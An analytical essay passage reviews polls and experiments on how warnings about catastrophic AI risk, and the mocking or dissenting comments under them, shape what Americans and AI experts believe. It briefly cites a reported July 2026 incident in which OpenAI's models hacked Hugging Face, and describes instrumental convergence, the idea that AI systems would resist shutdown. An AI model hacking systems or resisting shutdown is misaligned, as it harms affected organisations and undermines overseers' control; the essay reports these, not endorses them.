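- Between September 18 and 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said AI risks were "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
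- On September 15 and 16, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said they prioritized safety over innovation in AI, according to *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters.

The first gap is large and the second is small, which again shows how much the results depend on the question asked. Neither poll can measure the effect of the remark, because neither has a matching result from the week before. A pollster would have needed to interview the same people before and after September 14.

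The second poll suggests that Republicans don't simply copy Trump on this topic. While 77% of them approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% had no opinion on it. When asked about priorities, 42% of Republicans said Trump prioritizes innovation, but only 18% chose it as their own priority.

### What the trend says about mockery

Public concern about AI held steady or rose even though commenters, a news outlet and a president all mocked or dismissed warnings about it. Liberals became more worried, so ridicule does not make it impossible for a warning to spread. But without the mockery, the share of liberals who were worried might still have been 61%, or it might have been higher, perhaps 66%, so the surveys can't show whether mockery reduced concern.

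The steady figure for conservatives is just as hard to interpret. Nothing may have affected them, or the warnings may have made them more worried while mockery made them less worried, and the two effects canceled out.

National polls are also far too small to detect an effect of the size that experiments have found. In Donati and Song's experiment, opposing comments shifted attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. Suppose dismissive comments reduced worry about AI by the same amount among the people who read them. With about 45% of the public concerned, and answers that follow a bell curve, the share of concerned readers would fall by

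0.12 × 0.40 ≈ 0.048

or about five percentage points (0.40 is the height of the bell curve near its middle). If a fifth of adults read such threads, the national figure would fall by one point. YouGov's margin of error is almost four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change, a pollster would need about 39,000 people in each of two surveys, and even then the result would not show that comments were the cause.

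In the *New York Times* thread whose comments gabrielrecc counted, those that accepted the warning outnumbered those that dismissed it and got more upvotes, so calling the period one of mockery may also be too simple. If many threads were like that, comments could have helped spread worry.

### Other explanations for the change

People often take their positions on unfamiliar issues from politicians they trust. Trump has dismissed the danger, while the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen has called for the country to "pump the brakes", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Following political leaders would explain the split between left and right that YouGov found. It explains less well why some Republicans put safety first while believing that Trump doesn't. If conservatives were following Trump closely, their concern should have fallen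 since 2023.

News of AI incidents, such as the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, gives people a reason to worry that doesn't depend on anyone's comments. Quinnipiac's September release opens by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. But people of all political views could hear about the hack, so it doesn't explain why only liberals' views shifted, unless liberals followed the story more closely. The hack also didn't make people much more negative about AI in general. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March.

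The share of Americans who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72%, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. The March 2026 edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* also found that use was increasing while opinions of AI were worsening. Using AI might persuade people that it is powerful enough to be dangerous. In YouGov's older survey on causes of extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

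That correlation doesn't show that using AI causes worry, since people who follow technology news may be both keener to try AI and more aware of the warnings. Two other findings give stronger reasons to doubt that it does. Far more people used AI in 2026 than in early 2023, yet YouGov's national figure was almost the same. YouGov (2026) also found in March that 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal ones. If regular use made people fear extinction, conservatives should have become more worried than liberals.

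The September polls came shortly after Coxon resigned and Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed. In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill everyone are sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Engagious's first round of research provides the best evidence that such warnings affect liberals and conservatives differently. The company told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. That matches YouGov's trend, even though most Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies. But experts also issued prominent warnings in 2023, when liberals were no more worried than conservatives. Something must have made liberals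 more receptive since then, and politics is the obvious candidate. For instance, they may have come to see the AI industry as close to Trump.

Political cues and expert warnings together fit the figures better than incidents or personal use do. Both could have influenced belief even if comments had no effect, though comments may be one of the ways people hear about them. A survey can't separate these explanations, because the same people were exposed to all of these influences at the same time.

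### Do people misjudge how worried others are?

All of these polls measure people's own beliefs. Comments have affected readers' estimates of what others think more clearly than they have affected readers' own opinions, so it would help to know whether Americans can accurately guess how many others are worried about AI. No published survey appears to have asked them to guess.

Americans greatly underestimate how many others support climate policy. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, depending on the policy, but on average people guessed that 37% to 43% did. Conservatives underestimated support the most, but liberals also thought that supporters were in the minority.

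People around the world make the same mistake about climate action. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. It found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others were. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people privately share a view but wrongly believe that most others reject it.

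Some of this error may come from guessing rather than from comments, the media or politics. People who have no idea how many others agree tend to guess near 50%, which underestimates any large majority. But the average guesses about climate were below 50%, so people did not just pick the middle. They seem to have believed that most others disagreed.

There is good reason to expect a similar error about AI. Lee and colleagues found that Americans greatly overestimate how many social media users post toxic comments, so they may also overestimate how many people mock warnings about AI. But the error could be smaller, or even reversed, because polls about fear of AI made headlines in September 2026. Anyone who read that most Americans see a risk of extinction would have little reason to feel alone in worrying about it.

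A pollster testing whether people misjudge public opinion on AI risk should ask about a result far from 50%. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 45% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, so people guessing blindly at 50% would seem well informed. Quinnipiac found that 86% support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, so an average guess of 45% would reveal a real misjudgment. People would also need to hear the poll's exact wording, because someone asked only how many Americans "worry about AI extinction" could answer anything from 27% to 73% and find a poll that roughly agrees.

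If worried people underestimate how many others are worried, that might help explain why so few voters who expect extinction treat AI as a top issue. Someone who thinks nobody else is worried has little reason to raise the subject with friends or to expect a politician to act on it. The spiral of silence theory predicts the same thing, but both the underestimate and its effects are still guesses in the case of AI.

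## Experiments with warnings about AI

Experiments can separate the effect of warnings about AI from everything else that happened in 2026, which surveys can't do. Researchers have shown warnings to some people and not to others, or asked the same people about the risk before and after a warning. The results give a baseline for judging the effect of comments, because if a warning barely changes what readers believe, the comments below it can't undo much.

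### Headlines about extinction

A commenter on Slashdot's story about Hubinger called the warning "just a distraction". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. In three experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation) and one about the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing.

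The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31. This was only about half the effect found on the five-point scale, where a 0.25-point rise corresponds to about 0.56 points on the ten-point scale, and it was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. If the standard deviations were about 1.2 and 2.6, as is typical for such scales, the effects would be d ≈ 0.2 and d ≈ 0.1. Donati and Song's opposing comments had an effect of 0.12 on a different topic, so five alarming headlines and a few hostile comments may have effects of similar size.

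It is less clear whether the headlines made anyone think a catastrophe was more likely. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone can think AI is capable of causing extinction without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the coefficients they report for existential risk are all from the capability question.

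They also report how the existential headlines changed ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was still significant after the correction. The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger. So the evidence on public concern is against the Slashdot commenter. Warnings about extinction could still distract politicians or research funders, whom the experiments did not study.

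In every group, participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms. They rated the two about equal in impact, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps many people use rating scales to express general unease, as some respondents to YouGov's extinction questions seem to have done.

### A frightening article and a hopeful one

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna compared different ways of writing a warning about AI. The forum post *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the risks, another emphasized promising work to reduce them, and a third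 moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised risk ratings the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the existential risk "extremely low", and 9% of them called it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The frightening article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for regulating AI, with no significant differences between them.

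But readers found the frightening article less credible, and Johanna's analysis suggests this reduced its effect on their risk ratings. A commenter who calls an article alarmist may easily persuade readers who already find it a bit overwrought, although nobody has tested this.

The articles may have affected readers differently for reasons other than emotion. There was only one article of each kind, and the hopeful one included extra information about solutions. Learning that researchers are making progress on a danger is a good reason to rate it lower, however the reader feels. Johanna also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The finding that a warning raises risk ratings is more secure than the account of which emotions caused the increase.

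### Asking the same people before and after

Several other studies measured people's beliefs before and after a warning but had no control group. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, showed news articles or videos about AI to 500 Americans and Dutch people. According to its *Paper Summary*, the participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

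The increase of 6.8 percentage points probably overstates the video's effect. Participants gave a number in answer to the same question before and after watching a video about AI killing everyone, so they could easily guess which way the researchers expected the number to move. A control group that watched something else would have helped only partly, because its members would not have felt the same expectation.

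Asking people whether they have changed their minds provides even weaker evidence. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks. Some may have said so out of politeness.

#### The "Doomsday" packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", affects how people see it. To check that a single reading session could change views at all, they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI.

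A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the data are if there was a change than if there was none. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the view that AI is bad for society, which is overwhelming evidence of a change, and 37 for lower confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the fear that humans will lose control of AI, which is the measure closest to catastrophic risk.

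The result for safety testing is less reliable because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got the same questions in the same order. If the later questions were harder to answer optimistically, confidence would seem to fall without anyone changing their mind. The question about society doesn't have this problem because it was the same both times.

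The other 718 participants read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, some of which described AI in human terms. Their views changed by about the same amount either way. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. If that also holds for comments, a good argument against Hubinger's estimate would matter more than how the commenter phrases it. But it may not hold for insulting comments, because adding an insult is a much bigger change than replacing "thinks" with a more technical phrase.

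#### A book talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin moderated a discussion afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of 89 audience members. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that companies can develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it.

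The median rose from 50% to 70%, but it could only move in large steps, because people chose from seven ranges and each answer was counted as the middle of its range. Most people (61%) picked the same range both times.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
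| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. This fits Zerback and Fawzi's expectation that people are easier to influence on new issues, and suggests that comments about AI might also affect newcomers most. The bottom row is very weak evidence that experts became less worried, since 20% of ten people is two people. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk, and the talk may have changed how much people thought they had known.

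The audience was not representative of the general public. People who attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title are probably worried already, and their average starting estimate was already high, at 50.5%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the measured rise would be too large. The speaker was also one of the two people who analyzed the results.

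Still, the audience heard objections along with the argument, as readers do when an article has critical comments below it. Kestin objected, for example, that chatbots might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. Estimates rose despite the objections. But Soares could answer each one immediately, which Hubinger can't do in every thread. No other audience heard the talk without the objections, so their effect can't be measured.

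### Messages that make people act

A warning can change what people believe without leading them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, to find which would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Participants repeatedly saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

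Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The researchers, from the Seismic Foundation and its partners, campaign to get the public to demand AI regulation. In their paper, they argue for talking about everyday harms and then present the test. But they also worry about extinction, so they have no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

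This kind of test produces only a ranking. Someone who found all 18 messages frightening would still have to call some of them the least compelling. The ranking also depends on a few sentences per theme. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the theme's remaining messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

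Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so most of the public will dismiss a blunt message about extinction. If they mean that people won't believe the message, this doesn't fit the other experiments well. Johanna's most frightening article raised risk ratings the most, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made people more concerned about existential risks. People can believe a warning and still find a threat to their job a better reason to sign a petition, just as many voters who expect extinction don't list AI as a top issue.

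The reasons for worry that people find convincing may also have changed in 2026. In the first round of Engagious' research, warnings from AI executives failed to convince conservatives. The company then replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that talk of the danger no longer seemed like fearmongering.

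These were focus groups with no control group, and the script changed in other ways between the two rounds, such as by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. But if the finding holds up, a thread full of jokes about Skynet might weaken a warning less when the warning describes a real incident than when it relies on an executive's opinion, especially among readers who distrust AI companies.

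### Expert disagreement

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) ran an experiment similar to the randomized ones above, but with 111 AI experts, mostly academics, instead of the public. ("P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field randomly assigned each expert to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or, as a baseline, a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading.

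Experts seemed slightly more worried afterwards, but there was no clear effect, and the alarming readings produced much the same response as the magazine article. Field takes this as a sign that experts have firm worldviews, but the sample may simply have been too small to show an effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. With groups that small, two readings would have to differ in effect by about 0.85 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the experiments on the public suggests that a short text has such a large effect.

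The survey is more useful for what it reveals about disagreement. Before the reading, experts gave these answers, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
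| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers tend to cluster into two outlooks, that AI is a tool people can control or that it is an agent that may resist control. But many experts don't fit neatly into either. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must think both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

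Field suggests that much of the skepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to avoid being shut down. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Skepticism could also be the cause of the unfamiliarity, because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

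#### How large the disagreement is

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). For one wording with a median of 5%, the average was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher answers.

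Some researchers think the survey exaggerates the risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part because many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many other skeptics also declined, the published median would be too high.

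AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk and that researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human AI also gave a median of 5%. This addresses the worry that too many alarmed people took part, but not the possibility that skeptics refused. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. It doubts the share is that high and expects the effect to be small anyway. But only 15% of the people it contacted took part, so 10% of the rest would be 8.5% of everyone contacted, more than half the number who answered. If all of them had said 0%, the new median would be at about the 22nd percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which could be well below 5%. This is an extreme case based on a tiny poll, but refusals could have raised the median.

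A newer survey seems to have found something different. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named keeping AI under control or aligned with human values. The most common answer was malicious use by people, at 11%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, no risk was among the top three concerns of more than 27% of them.

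O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the focus on extinction, but it doesn't contradict a median of 5%. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could easily worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey shows only that few researchers put extinction first, so many of them could still think it is possible.

AI models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than experts' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the middle 90% of models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. A reader who asks a chatbot to settle an argument in a comment thread may therefore get a reasonable estimate but little sense of how much experts disagree.

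#### Why dissent means something different here

A comment that rejects human-caused climate change misleads readers who take it as a sign of scientific doubt, because very few climate scientists hold that view. But a commenter who says that many experts consider AI risk overstated is right. Even the claim that AI doesn't want anything, one of the common dismissals in the *New York Times* thread, resembles a view that 37% of Field's experts share. The people who give the starkest warnings acknowledge the dispute. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, names the prominent AI scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as holding the opposite view.

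A reader who lowers their estimate after reading a dissenting comment has not necessarily made a mistake. Suppose someone has heard only Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and assumes every expert agrees with it. Learning that half of the researchers surveyed said 5% or less is a good reason to lower their estimate a little. But the same fact should raise the estimate of someone who thought no serious researcher believes in the danger. Accurate information about expert opinion would bring high and low estimates closer together, whereas a thread that mentions only the skeptics would lower them all.

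A comment thread can also exaggerate real dissent among experts. Roughly four in ten of Field's experts think the risks are overstated, so a thread in which eight in ten replies are dismissive would make that view look far more common than it is among them. Someone defending the warning can't reply that the experts agree, as a defender of climate science could. They can truthfully say only that belief in a sizable chance of disaster is mainstream but disputed among AI researchers.

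### No direct test of comments under AI warnings

No published experiment appears to have varied the comments under a warning about AI, so no one has directly tested whether such comments change what readers believe about catastrophic AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi showed headlines without comments, and researchers tested the articles in the Oxford experiment and the Doomsday packet on their own.

Researchers have tested how comments affect readers of news on subjects other than AI. In *Contested Certainty and Credibility* (2023), 426 people read a medical news story with supporting comments, dissenting comments or none. Some comments told personal stories and others cited scientific evidence. The comments affected how relevant and how uncertain readers found the story, and how they perceived the risk. However, the story was not very controversial, so the experiment does not show how readers would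 respond when experts are divided.
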